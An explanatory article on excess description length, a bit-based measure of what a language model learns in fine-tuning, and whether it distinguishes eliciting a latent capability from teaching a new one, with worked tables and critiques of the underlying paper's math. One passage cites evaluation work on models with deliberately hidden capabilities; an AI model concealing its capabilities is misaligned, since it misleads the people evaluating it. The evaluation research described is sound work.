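# Whether the information a language model gains in training predicts its emergent capabilities

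## What is being predicted, and from what

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes the parameters step by step to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text.

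Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first pretrain it on a very large and mixed collection of data, which produces a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later, in fine-tuning, developers train the model further, usually on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as answering medical questions or following instructions.

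A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved at one point in training. Checkpoints let researchers test a model as it was before it gained a particular capability. Pythia, a public suite of language models, comes with 154 checkpoints for each training run: one at the start, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

Throughout training, developers track the loss, a penalty that is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct output. They compute it on the training examples and on held-out examples, which come from the same source but are never used for training. A model can lower its training loss by memorizing examples, but its held-out loss falls only if it has learned something that applies to new examples, which is roughly what "generalizable information" means in the work discussed below.

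### Loss as a number of bits

The loss on an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A correct answer has a loss of 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2, 2 bits if 1/4, 10 bits if 1/1024, and 0 bits if the model was certain of it.

Loss is measured here in bits, the binary digits of a message. Suppose two people have identical copies of the model and the same question, and one wants to send the other the correct answer. They can agree on a code that gives shorter codewords to answers the model considers more likely. If the model considers four answers equally likely, the codewords can be 00, 01, 10 and 11, so sending the correct answer takes two bits. When an answer runs over several tokens, the probabilities multiply, so the losses add. For example, three tokens at probability 1/2 each give a loss of 3 bits. (Training software often uses natural logarithms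 and gives the loss in nats. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts it to bits.) Probabilities that are not powers of one half give fractional losses, which make sense as average lengths over many messages.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) starts from this equivalence. A model that predicts well can encode the right answers compactly, so any improvement in prediction saves bits. If fine-tuning lowers the held-out loss from 2 bits per answer to half a bit, each new answer takes 1.5 fewer bits to send. The paper proposes excess description length (EDL) as a measure of how much of the information in the training data ended up in the parameters in a form that helps on new data. EDL compares the model's losses on examples the first time it is trained on them with its held-out loss at the end of training.

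### Capabilities that appear abruptly

Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks sometimes stay flat for a long while and then rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and adds that such an ability could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on these problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at the 13-billion-parameter version, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations, so the threshold does not depend on the task alone.

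An emergent capability is an ability that is absent or near chance in smaller or earlier models and that appears, often abruptly, with more training or scale. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti et al., 2025) found this definition to be the most used in the academic literature. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a critique from complex-systems research, reserves the word "emergence" for cases where a system reorganizes itself so that a new and often smaller description is enough to predict its behavior. A jump in a test score is not by itself evidence of such a reorganization. The first definition is the relevant one for information gain.

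"Earlier" matters as much as "smaller" because the same thing happens within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia models of five sizes, with ten runs per size from different random starting parameters. In one task, the model sees a string of the form "1 … 9 1 … 8" and has to continue the repetition with 9. The paper defines the point of emergence as the first training step at which the correct token becomes the model's most likely one, and estimates this step as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passes and the one before it.

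A definition of that kind turns a probability into a yes or no, so the probability can change a lot before the score does. Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 and, some thousands of steps later, 0.3, while a wrong token stays at 0.4. The loss has dropped from 3.3 bits to 1.7, but the score is still zero. Wei and colleagues saw this pattern on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. The loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, even while their scores were still near chance.

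Wei and colleagues point out that scoring without partial credit cannot fully explain emergence, since they also found jumps on classification tasks. Watching the loss will not always reveal a capability in advance either, because measures in bits are finer than scores but a finer measure can still jump. When Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the correct token, it stayed very small until the point of emergence and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

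### Elicited or taught

When a model gets better at a task during fine-tuning, the training may have brought out a capability the model already had (elicitation) or given it one it lacked (teaching). Prompting can also elicit a capability.

Donoway and colleagues write that a latent capability may be indistinguishable from an absent one if one compares only demonstrated behaviour. Imagine giving two base models a chemistry test with four options per question. The first model's pretraining data contained plenty of chemistry, and it completes textbook passages correctly, but it has not connected the letters A to D with the options beside them, so it spreads its probability evenly over the letters. The second has learned no chemistry and also spreads its probability evenly. Before any further training, both score 25%. Both also have a loss of exactly 2 bits per question, so measuring loss instead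 does not help.

Training data has to supply less to a model that already has a skill than to one that lacks it. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately simple example, a learner choosing from a list of candidate rules. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might acceptably answer "4", "a simple addition problem", or "2 × 2", depending on the task. A model that can produce all three only needs to learn which one the questioner wants. If there are eight equally plausible rules and an example fits just one of them, that example removes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty and identifies the rule. A model that cannot add can't learn the task this way, because the correct rule is not on its list. Donoway and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a description of how neural networks learn, and real fine-tuning is surely messier. But it shows why a handful of examples could produce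 a large improvement without containing the skill that improved.

The score after training is not a much better guide, because elicitation and teaching both raise accuracy, and more data raises it further in both cases.

A low score under prompting is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared techniques for drawing out capabilities in models known to have hidden ones. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning brought the hidden capability out. Hofstätter et al. therefore recommend fine-tuning, where possible, for evaluations that people need to trust. But fine-tuning can also teach a model the task, so a higher score afterward shows that the model can do the task now, not whether it could before.

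Whether a capability is absent or latent affects what other people could make the model do. Take a model that scores at chance on a test of dangerous laboratory skills. If the capability is absent, someone who wants it has to assemble data that contains the skill and train the model on it. If it is latent, a few well-chosen examples may be enough, so people with limited resources could bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. When anyone can download a model's parameters, outsiders can fine-tune it themselves, and the developer cannot take the release back.

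The number of training examples is a poor measure of the information in them, which is why there is interest in measuring that information in bits. The same report mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples written by stronger models. Each example may be a long worked solution, and the count does not show whether those solutions taught new skills or only a format for using existing ones.

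Many real cases are a mixture. Fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, can show a model how to use information it already has and also add some new facts, so it makes sense to ask which accounts for most of the improvement.

### What "predicts" means

In *Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Donoway and her co-authors try to answer that question by measurement. They write in the abstract that the amount of generalizable information language models learn in training "predicts the origins of their emergent capabilities". They find that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits in a single example. They also find that EDL follows different patterns in elicitation and teaching as the amount of information grows.

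The prediction is about the *origins* of capabilities rather than the capabilities themselves. A capability's origin here means whether the model had it before the training in question or got it from that training. The meaning of "emergent" has also shifted a little. Wei and colleagues compared separate models of increasing size, and Baherwani and colleagues compared checkpoints of one pretraining run, while in *Bits That Count* the capabilities appear during fine-tuning. "Predicts" can mean at least three things, which support very different uses.

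Predicting can mean explaining after the fact, as when a doctor says that a blood marker predicts which infection a patient already has. In the same sense, the information a model absorbed during a training run can predict whether the run elicited a capability or taught it. The run must be over, because EDL uses the final model's held-out loss. A fair test needs cases where the experimenters know the right answer independently, for instance because they put the capability in the model themselves.

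*Predicting how a training method will perform.* Full fine-tuning changes every parameter of a model. LoRA saves computing resources by freezing the original model and training a small set of added weights, called the adapter. A small adapter can hold only a limited amount of information, and Donoway and her co-authors claim that limits on the information per trainable parameter robustly predict when LoRA and similar methods will do worse than full fine-tuning. A developer with an estimate of how many bits a task requires could compare it with the size of an adapter before training the adapter. But that estimate would normally come from an earlier run in which a model learned the same task or a similar one.

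*Forecasting a capability before it appears* means predicting, from models that cannot do a task, whether a later model will do it and at what scale or training step. Wei and colleagues recount a case where experts got this wrong. GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, then rose above chance at 540 billion parameters, so greater scale was enough. It is not clear that tracking the loss would have improved the forecast, since Wei and colleagues say their own loss measurements do not make it possible to predict the scale at which an ability emerges.

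The abstract of *Bits That Count* claims explanation and method prediction, but not forecasting. This is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines an emergent capability partly as one that is hard to foresee "even with full information about the training setup", because it is possible to identify where a capability came from without having been able to predict that it would appear.

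Donoway and colleagues raise an open question closer to forecasting, which is whether the growth of EDL with dataset size could reveal, from early training data, the best performance a model will eventually reach on a task. Even if it could, the forecast would cover only a task that someone had already chosen and begun to train on. Their analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples with correct answers, whereas the abilities that Wei and colleagues described mostly came from pretraining. Forecasts of those abilities would also have to account for chance. In the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, some of the smaller Pythia models learned the repetition task and others of the same size never did, depending on the random starting point, so for models like these a forecast from size alone could give at most a probability.

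## Computing information gain from a training log

Donoway and colleagues define excess description length by imagining a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. She could send him the new parameters, but for a large model that might take billions of bits. Bob already has the model from before the fine-tuning and the questions in her dataset, but not the answers. If Alice sends him the answers, he can do the fine-tuning himself.

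### Sending the answers

For Bob to end up with the same model, the two must agree beforehand on everything that affects training. That includes the order of the examples, the learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the parameters) and the seed for any random choices. They then work through the dataset in step:

1. Both run their copy of the model on the next question and get the same probabilities for the possible answers.
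2. Alice sends Bob the correct answer in a code based on those probabilities, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on that answer.
3. Both update their models on the question and its answer. The two models remain identical.

After the last example Bob has all the answers and an exact copy of the trained model, and Alice has not sent a single parameter. This scheme is prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"). The total length of Alice's messages is the prequential codelength:

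codelength = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Here n is the number of examples and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it. The model can't have memorized the example by then, so ℓᵢ is in effect a held-out loss.

Training software calculates the loss on each batch of examples before it updates the model, and usually logs it. The log of the first pass through the data therefore already contains the codelength, apart from some unit conversion, and no data actually has to be sent. If a log shows an average loss of 0.9 nats on a batch of 32 one-token answers, the batch adds 32 × 0.9 / 0.69, or about 42 bits. Later passes don't count because Bob already has the answers, so Alice has nothing more to send. Donoway and colleagues also advise scoring only the answer tokens, because otherwise the total includes the information needed to learn how the answers are laid out.

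### Subtracting the final loss

The codelength overstates what the model learned, since some of what Alice sends is unpredictable. If human annotators disagree about which film reviews are positive, even a perfect model will spend bits on their labels. EDL removes this part by subtracting what the finished model would still need for the same number of new answers:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_final

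L_final is the held-out loss at the end of training, regardless of the number of passes. The codelength is the whole area under the curve on a graph of first-pass loss against the number of examples. EDL is the part of that area above a horizontal line at L_final. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses nearly the same picture, but places the line at the final model's loss on the training examples.

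Take two runs of eight examples each, both of which end at a held-out loss of 0.4 bits:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: loss before update | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Run A: excess over 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Run B: loss before update | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
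| Run B: excess over 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

The finished model would need 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 bits for eight new answers, so EDL is 8.0 − 3.2 = 4.8 bits for run A and 4.9 − 3.2 = 1.7 bits for run B. Both runs start at 2.0 bits per answer and finish at 0.4, so testing the models only before and after training would not reveal the difference. The model in run B got close to its final value after one example, as one would expect if it already had the skill, while the model in run A needed more examples.

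Further passes over the same examples can raise EDL without adding to the codelength, because Alice has already sent the answers. If more passes over run A's eight examples lower its held-out loss from 0.5 after the first pass to 0.4, EDL rises from 4.0 to 4.8 bits.

A low EDL can also mean that the model learned nothing. A run that stays at 2.0 bits throughout has an EDL of zero. Donoway and colleagues therefore associate elicitation with an EDL that is small relative to the improvement.

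Small values of EDL are hard to measure because the formula multiplies the held-out loss by n, which also multiplies any error in the estimate of that loss. With 10,000 training examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the held-out loss shifts EDL by 100 bits. That hardly matters if the model absorbed 50,000 bits, but it would be much larger than the value being measured if elicitation took only a few bits. The order of the examples also adds noise, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every run or averaging over several orders.

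### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best model of a dataset is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. The most direct way to apply it, sending the parameters and then the data, works badly for neural networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives the example of a network with a million 32-bit parameters. Sending those parameters would take about 200 times as many bits as sending the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, without a model.

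Prequential coding avoids this overhead. It goes back to 1984, to Philip Dawid's work on sequential prediction and a paper by Rissanen. Blier and Ollivier applied it to deep networks and found that the networks compress data very well. Encoding the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took 4,100 bits instead of 199,000. They suggested that the codelength minus the final model's loss on the same data could be read as the amount of information the parameters contain about the data.

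Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used the codelength to study what language models represent internally. They trained small classifiers to read a word's part of speech from the internal activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed, randomly chosen tag and trained classifiers to predict that instead. On ELMo's top layer, the classifier learned both tasks, with 97.3% accuracy on the real tags and 89.4% on the random ones. The codelength showed more clearly how much harder the random tags were to learn, since they took 717,000 bits to send and the real tags took 115,000.

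EDL differs from these versions in two ways. It subtracts the loss on held-out data, whereas both Blier and Ollivier and, later, Voita and Titov subtracted the loss on the training data. It also takes all its losses from one continuous run. The earlier methods stopped at intervals to train a model thoroughly on all the data sent so far, then used that model to encode the next block. A single run takes much less compute, but each intermediate model has had only one update per batch and may predict worse than it could have after thorough training on the same examples.

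### Surplus description length

The other close relative of EDL comes from Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They wanted to compare ways of representing data, and they objected that a comparison by codelength depends on the size of the dataset. In their MNIST experiment, one representation had the shortest codelength with 60 examples and a different one with 31,936. (EDL also changes with dataset size, and differently for elicitation and teaching.)

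Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length (SDL) sets a target loss that counts as solving the task and adds up only the loss above it, over an unlimited stream of examples. Once the learner reaches the target, more data doesn't change the total. If the data run out before then, their software reports the result as a lower bound.

Donoway and colleagues use a version for n examples, with the best achievable loss L* as the target:

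SDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L*

SDL and EDL contain the same codelength, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the final terms:

EDL = SDL + n × (L* − L_final)

A model's final loss can't be lower than the best achievable loss, so the added term is zero or negative and EDL is never larger than SDL. If the best achievable loss in the example above were 0.3, SDL would be 5.6 bits for run A and 2.5 bits for run B, in each case 0.8 bits more than EDL.

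Anyone can compute EDL, whereas L* is usually unknown. However, a run that ends at a worse loss has a higher baseline and so, for the same codelength, a lower EDL. Two EDL values are easiest to compare when both runs reached about the same held-out loss, as A and B did.

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL per example converges to SDL per example as the data grow, provided that training approaches the best achievable loss. The difference between the totals can still grow. For simple models, they mention that the gap between the model's loss and the best achievable loss can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. If that gap is 0.01 bits at 10,000 examples, the totals differ by 100 bits. At a million examples, the gap is 0.001 bits, but the totals differ by 1,000 bits.

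### How EDL relates to the improvement in loss

Write L₀ for the model's expected loss before training and L̄ for its average expected loss over the first pass. EDL adds up the excess over the final loss, so the expected EDL per example is L̄ − L_final. The total improvement therefore splits into two parts:

L₀ − L_final = (L₀ − L̄) + EDL/n

If we take the losses in the table as expected losses, run A has an average of 1.0, and its improvement of 1.6 bits splits into 1.0 + 0.6. Run B's average is about 0.61, and the same improvement splits into roughly 1.39 + 0.21.

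Donoway and colleagues describe L₀ − L̄ as loss reduction "before substantial learning occurs", but in run B it is large because the model learned almost everything at once. They also call EDL an upper bound on the improvement. If the expected loss never rises during training, this is true of the total EDL, because the excess on the first example equals the whole improvement and the other examples can only add to it. EDL/n is a lower bound under the same condition, because L₀ − L̄ can't be negative.

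With eight examples and an improvement of 1.6 bits, EDL must lie between 1.6 and 12.8 bits. It is 1.6 if the model learns everything from the first example, and 12.8 if it learns nothing during the first pass and everything in later ones. When the starting loss, final loss and number of examples are fixed, EDL measures how quickly the loss fell.

### Can EDL be negative?

A negative amount of absorbed information would make little sense, and Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero in expectation, meaning on average over random draws of the data. Their proof assumes that no update, on average, raises the model's expected loss on new data. Because example i is new to the model, the expected value of ℓᵢ equals the model's expected held-out loss at that point, Lᵢ₋₁. The expected EDL is therefore the sum of the expected differences Lᵢ₋₁ − L_final. Under the assumption, the final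 expected loss is no higher than the expected loss at any earlier point, so none of these differences is negative and their sum is at least zero.

The result depends on that assumption, which the paper calls population-monotonicity. It must also hold in later passes, when the model is training on examples it has already seen and could be memorizing them. Donoway and colleagues say that it holds for small enough learning rates on smooth losses, and when early stopping prevents overfitting. It can fail if the learning rate is so large that the loss oscillates, if training goes on too long, or if the model memorizes at the expense of generalizing. They acknowledge that the expected EDL can then be negative. Noise alone can also make the EDL of a single run slightly negative.

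### Random labels

One way to check EDL is to train on random answers, which contain nothing to learn. For example, the training set could be 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, where the "correct" option is chosen at random. The best any model can do on new questions is to give each option a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits per question.

The first pass should then take about 2,000 bits. Blier and Ollivier prove that no method can do much better. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and short messages can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so a random sequence has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting in under 1,989 bits. If the held-out loss also stays at 2 bits, EDL is 2,000 − 1,000 × 2 = 0. Donoway and colleagues conclude that a substantially positive EDL must come from learnable structure, and that random labels should give about zero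 however long training lasts.

The proof that the expected EDL is zero on random labels, however long the model trains, relies on an assumption that memorizing those labels breaks. It takes its lower limit from the non-negativity theorem, which assumes that updates do not worsen the expected loss. A model that starts by assigning a probability of 1/4 to each option is already at the optimum, so any update that changes its predictions on new questions makes them worse.

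The effect can be large, because neural networks can memorize random labels completely, and a model that has done so may be confidently wrong about new questions. If its held-out loss rises to 5 bits, EDL is 2,000 − 5,000 = −3,000 bits. Donoway and colleagues argue that memorization might lengthen the codelength slightly while the held-out loss stays at least 2 bits, so that the net effect is about zero. But the held-out loss can rise far above 2 bits. The control should work if the experimenters stop training when the held-out loss stops improving, which happens almost immediately with random labels.

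EDL on random labels can also be a little above zero because the model learns the answer format. A base model may start at 3 bits because it gives half its probability to tokens other than the letters A to D. Training on random answers can teach it to use only those four letters. This also helps on new questions, so it belongs in EDL.

The random-label case also shows why the choice of loss to subtract matters. After memorization the training loss is near zero, so the codelength minus the training loss is about 2,000 bits, none of which help on new questions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this quantity prequential regret in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They prove that on average it is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, under a condition that fails when a model underfits or memorizes strongly. In their tests on image classifiers, regret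 correlated above 0.9 with the gap between held-out and training performance. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, since regret equals EDL plus n times the gap in loss. Three of their 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a harder image set, had negative regret, and all three were severely underfit.

Regret needs no held-out data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction as a convenient first estimate of the structure in pretraining data, but calls it "not rigorous". The held-out loss seems clearly better for separating what generalizes from what a model has only memorized.

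### The learning rate problem

If EDL measures how quickly the loss fell, anything that slows training will raise it, including bad settings. For example, retraining the model from run B on the same eight examples with a learning rate that is much too low might give first-pass losses of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and so on down to 1.3, for a codelength of 13.2 bits. With enough further passes, the model still reaches a loss of 0.4. EDL is then 13.2 − 3.2 = 10.0 bits instead of 1.7, more than twice that of run A.

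The model's prior abilities have not changed, but someone comparing this run with run A would conclude that only run B's model needed teaching. Stopping after the first pass would not fix this. If the held-out loss at that point were 1.2, EDL would be 3.6 bits, still about twice the original value, for a much smaller improvement.

Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that a low learning rate inflates the codelength, and that from the codelength alone it can be hard to tell whether the model compresses poorly or the settings were poorly chosen. They present EDL as an improvement because it also takes final performance into account, but EDL contains the same codelength, and subtracting the final loss does not remove the inflation.

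A higher learning rate can raise or lower the codelength, since a rate can be too high or too low. The main text of their paper suggests that an aggressive rate may raise it through worse early predictions, while the proof in the appendix uses a case where the higher rate lowers it. Network size can matter in a similar way. Blier and Ollivier found that large networks may overfit when they have seen only a few examples, which adds to the codelength early in training. After 1,000 examples, one of their image networks needed fewer bits per label than no model at all, but it took 5,000 examples to make up for the extra bits it had used at the start.

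Donoway and colleagues reply that EDL's dependence on the training procedure is "not a defect but a feature". Procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data, and anyone comparing EDL values should hold the procedure fixed or vary it deliberately. This seems reasonable when comparing two versions of the same model, one of which has had extra training beforehand.

A fixed training procedure is less satisfactory for comparing different models. A learning rate that suits a model with 1 billion parameters may be a bad choice for one with 14 billion. If both use the same rate, the difference in their EDL reflects how well the rate suits each model as well as what each could already do. Tuning the learning rate separately for each model avoids this problem, but then the procedure is no longer fixed. Whitney and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in SDL and suggested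 that future work might combine the results of a set of algorithms.

One could train each model at several learning rates and keep the lowest EDL among the runs that reach the same held-out loss. That value would be the fewest bits known to be enough to reach that loss, though a better procedure might need fewer. Low values are therefore more informative than high ones. If a model improves a great deal and its EDL is low, at least one procedure produced that improvement with little information. A high EDL may mean that the model lacked the skill or that the training was inefficient.

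Even the low values leave out the information Bob needs to know which learning rate Alice chose, which takes 3 bits if she picked one out of eight. Blier and Ollivier reasonably treat the bits needed to send such settings as negligible, because their codelengths run to thousands of bits. But 3 bits matter when the claim is that a few bits were enough to elicit a capability.

### Prediction and understanding

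Donoway and colleagues stress that EDL measures predictive compression, not knowledge or understanding. It does not depend on how a model came to predict better. If the correct option in a set of medical questions tends to be the longest, a model that learns to pick the longest option will do better on held-out questions from the same source, and EDL will count that improvement just as it would count one that came from learning medicine. A model that already understands medicine and answers the questions well will have a low EDL, because fine-tuning has little left to improve.

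## How information gain grows when a capability is elicited or taught

A high EDL can come from a missing skill or from inefficient training, so a single value does not settle whether a run taught a capability or elicited it. Donoway and colleagues look instead at how EDL changes with the size of the training set. They divide it by the number of examples and expect two different curves, which they call signatures:

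- *Elicitation:* EDL per example falls steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples show the model what to do and later ones add little.
- *Teaching:* EDL per example may rise at first, while the model is still putting the skill together. It falls once further examples mostly repeat what the model knows.

*Bits That Count* reports distinct signatures for elicitation and teaching in experiments on several model families, but the theoretical argument for them relies on toy models that each isolate one effect. Some of the mathematics in these models needs correcting.

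### Why one training run is not enough

Runs A and B, the two eight-example runs used earlier to illustrate EDL, show both curves. If each run had stopped sooner, after one pass over a smaller dataset, the loss on the next example could serve as its held-out loss. With one example, encoding that example takes run A 2.0 bits and its held-out loss is 1.6 bits, so its EDL is 0.4 bits.

| Training examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
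|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: EDL per example | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Run B: EDL per example | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Run A: average excess over 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Run A rises until the fourth example and then falls, while run B falls from the start. The bottom row shows the result of a shortcut that uses only the log of the full eight-example run and averages the excess over its final loss of 0.4. That average always falls as long as the loss keeps falling, so every successful run would look like elicitation.

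To plot the real curve, experimenters have to train a separate copy of the starting model at each dataset size and subtract that copy's held-out loss. Whitney and colleagues likewise plot loss against dataset size by training a new predictor for each point. This method is still approximate, because an exact codelength would require retraining from scratch for every new example, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* points out.

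The smallest datasets matter most because a rise would show up there, but they also give the noisiest values. Donoway and colleagues estimate that the uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. A convincing curve therefore needs several runs at each small size, each on a different sample of the data.

A short formula explains the two shapes. Write L(n) for the held-out loss after training on n examples, and assume a single pass with settings that do not depend on n. One more example adds L(n) to the codelength and changes the amount to subtract from n × L(n) to (n + 1) × L(n + 1). On average, then:

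EDL(n + 1) − EDL(n) = (n + 1) × [L(n) − L(n + 1)]

The same drop in loss adds more to EDL the later it comes. A drop of 1 bit adds 1 bit to EDL if the first example causes it, and 500 bits if the 500th does. EDL per example rises as long as each new example adds more than the average so far.

Anything that delays the drop, such as a bad learning rate, can therefore make EDL per example rise. In the earlier example where run B's model trained much too slowly, the loss fell by only 0.1 bits per example. After a single pass, EDL per example would climb from 0.10 bits with one example to 0.40 with seven, as if the model were acquiring a new skill. Training for longer at each dataset size can correct this. If the skill is latent, and enough passes over even one example bring the held-out loss down to 0.4, then EDL per example starts at 1.6 bits and falls to 1.25 with eight examples. These values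 are still far too high, but the curve falls, as it should for a latent skill. The curve's shape seems more reliable than its values, provided that every run continues until its held-out loss stops improving.

### Learning a set of concepts

The predicted rise when a capability is taught comes from a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to complete a set of coupons. Donoway and colleagues imagine a task made up of K concepts. Each training example involves one concept, chosen at random with equal probability. At first the model has learned none of the concepts. It learns each one from a single example and saves D bits on every later example of that concept.

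Let u = n/K, the average number of examples per concept. The probability that a particular concept has not come up in n examples is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, or about e^(−u). EDL then follows in two steps:

1. The first example of each concept costs D extra bits. After n examples the model has met about K(1 − e^(−u)) concepts, so the codelength includes KD(1 − e^(−u)) extra bits.
2. A new example involves an unseen concept with probability e^(−u), so the held-out loss includes an extra D × e^(−u) bits. EDL subtracts n times this amount, which equals KD × u × e^(−u).

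Any loss that remains on known concepts appears in both terms and cancels. The result is

EDL = KD[1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)]

For 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, the formula gives:

| Training examples (n) | 50 | 100 | 179 | 461 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts seen | 39 | 63 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Total EDL (bits) | 18 | 53 | 107 | 189 | 200 |
| EDL per example (bits) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

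EDL per example peaks at 179 examples, or 1.79 times the number of concepts. Total EDL levels off at 200 bits, which is all the information there was to learn.

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a given concept has appeared at least twice, so total EDL is about 2 bits for every concept that has appeared more than once. Concepts that have appeared only once don't add to the total, even though one example is enough to learn a concept. If many concepts in a dataset have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the held-out loss on those missing concepts cancels what the model gained from the ones it saw once.

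The paper's proposition about this model wrongly places the accelerating phase of total EDL where n approaches K ln K, which is about 461 examples for 100 concepts. By the formula, each additional example adds D × u × e^(−u) bits, which is largest at u = 1, or 100 examples. Total EDL therefore stops accelerating at that point, when each new example adds 0.74 bits. At 461 examples, each new one adds only 0.09 bits, and total EDL has already reached 189 of the 200 bits.

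The mistake probably comes from mixing two models of the task. The paper's main text describes a task in which the model must see every concept before it can generalize, while the derivation in the appendix assumes that each concept helps on its own. K ln K matters in the all-or-nothing version because it is roughly the number of examples needed to see every concept. In that version, the held-out loss would stay 2 bits too high until the last concept appeared, on average at the 519th example. A 2-bit drop that late adds about 1,040 bits to EDL, five times as much as when each concept helps on its own, and the peak in EDL per example moves from 179 examples to roughly 700. The amount of information a task appears to contain therefore depends heavily on whether partial knowledge helps.

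Elicitation fits the same model if K is very small. With a single 2-bit concept, EDL per example is 2 bits with one training example, 1 bit with two and 0.67 bits with three. So in this model, elicitation and teaching produce the same curve, except that the peak comes earlier for elicitation. If an experiment's smallest dataset had 200 examples, all its measurements for the 100-concept task would be to the right of the peak. The curve would fall steadily, which would suggest elicitation even though the model being trained had learned none of the concepts beforehand.

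If a model already knows 90 of the 100 concepts, each of the remaining ten still appears in one example in a hundred, so the curve keeps its shape and still peaks at 179 examples, but at a tenth of the height. The improvement in held-out loss is also a tenth as large, 0.2 bits instead of 2. The ratio of total EDL to improvement, which Donoway and colleagues expect to be small in elicitation, is therefore the same for this model as for one that knows nothing. In this case, the height of the curve indicates how much the model had left to learn better than the ratio does.

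### Common and uncommon concepts

Real concepts are not equally common, and this changes the shape of the curve. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzed a similar learner, which memorizes the label of every item it sees and makes errors only on new items. When all items are equally common, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples n, as the held-out loss does in the coupon model. But in many kinds of data, including the words in a text, a few items are very common and many are rare. If the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i^(α+1), the error follows a power law, falling in proportion to 1/n^β, where β = α/(1 + α).

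Take α = 1. The most common concept then makes up 61% of all examples, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the loss eventually falls in proportion to 1/√n. If each concept is worth 2 bits, EDL per example works out at 0.80 bits with one training example, 0.74 with two, 0.66 with three and about 0.13 with a hundred. It falls from the very beginning. The model has to learn every single concept from the data, which is teaching by any definition, and yet the curve is the one that is supposed to indicate elicitation. (A gentler decline in frequency brings the early rise back.)

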